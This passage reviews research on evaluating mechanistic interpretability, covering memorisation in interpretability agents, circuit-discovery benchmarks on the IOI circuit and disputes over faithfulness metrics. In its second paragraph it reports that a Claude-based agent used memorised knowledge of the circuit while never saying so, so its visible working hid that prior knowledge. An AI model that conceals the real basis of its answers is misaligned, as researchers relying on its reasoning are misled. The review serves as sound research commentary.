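Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found direct evidence of this kind of memory. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each part did. The agent could examine attention patterns, patch activations and write new test sentences. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

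The team then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiments. Claude listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles. Its induction and S-inhibition heads matched the published list exactly, but it added two heads to the duplicate-token class. During the analysis, Claude had never said that it recognised the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so reading its working would not have revealed this prior knowledge.

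To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

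Published findings can also be doubtful. Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't treat a published result as the correct answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wang and colleagues' grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings. The published grouping reflects real similarities between heads, but 0.21 is far from a clean separation.

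### One answer key, many circuits

The IOI circuit remains a standard check for new tools. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested six of its search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, calling IOI "a behavior whose mechanism is already known". For each method, they counted how many of 15 published heads appeared among its top 15 parts.

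| Method | Score when other parts get values from altered sentences | Score when other parts are set to zero | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

CD-T reproduced the model's behaviour well without ranking any of the published heads highly. Seth and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both overlap and faithfulness. But the answer key is also incomplete because it lists only heads. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 parts are blocks of neurons, and all twelve count as misses whether or not the model depends on them.

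Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used published circuits more cautiously in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, starting from four, including IOI, without assuming that the published versions were best. They replaced some of each circuit's parts with others, keeping its size the same, and compared the usual faithfulness score with how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

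For pairs of circuits that included the published IOI circuit, the measures ranked the two in opposite orders 4.4% of the time when the replacement values came from other sentences. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit then lost an average of only 0.33 percentage points, about one answer in 300. When the faithfulness score was computed with averages instead, the measures disagreed 33.9% of the time and the average loss was 6.6 points.

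Geng and colleagues blame the replacement values, which put the remaining parts in conditions that never occur in the intact model. Restoring some of the normal signals corrected the order in 96 of 100 selected cases. Their measure of agreement also comes from circuits running on replaced values, so it doesn't directly measure the intact model either. Still, the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of new sentences, so it remains a good circuit even if it is not the only one.

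Chen and colleagues, who found the rival IOI circuits, go further and reject the idea of a single correct circuit against which to score tools. The published heads are still useful for checking new software, because they come from experiments on the intact model. If a tool misses all of them, the miss needs explaining, but low overlap alone does not show that the tool's circuit is wrong.

### How strict should the early tests have been?

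Some researchers think early work deserved a looser standard. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on methods or on what counts as a result. They modeled their approach on natural science, where careful description often comes before measurement. Trott still calls the field arguably pre-paradigmatic. On this view, an exploratory paper succeeds if it states its uncertainty openly and gives others something definite to test. The IOI study met both conditions, and it reported its own failed test.

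*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the opposite view, that the stricter tests came late. It traces comparisons with random networks to 2018 and 2019 studies of probes, and cites a 2018 study in which maps of the pixels that influence a classifier still looked plausible after the researchers randomised its weights. Neuroscience and psychology had also already had public crises over false positives. Mueller and colleagues also complain that researchers often compared new methods using improvised tests whose results may not generalise.

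The criticism that the field adopted these checks late is fair for the easiest ones, since researchers in 2020 could already randomise a network's weights or look at a neuron's responses on a second dataset. It is less fair for the others, because Tracr did not exist until 2023 and formal proofs still cannot cover a whole language model.
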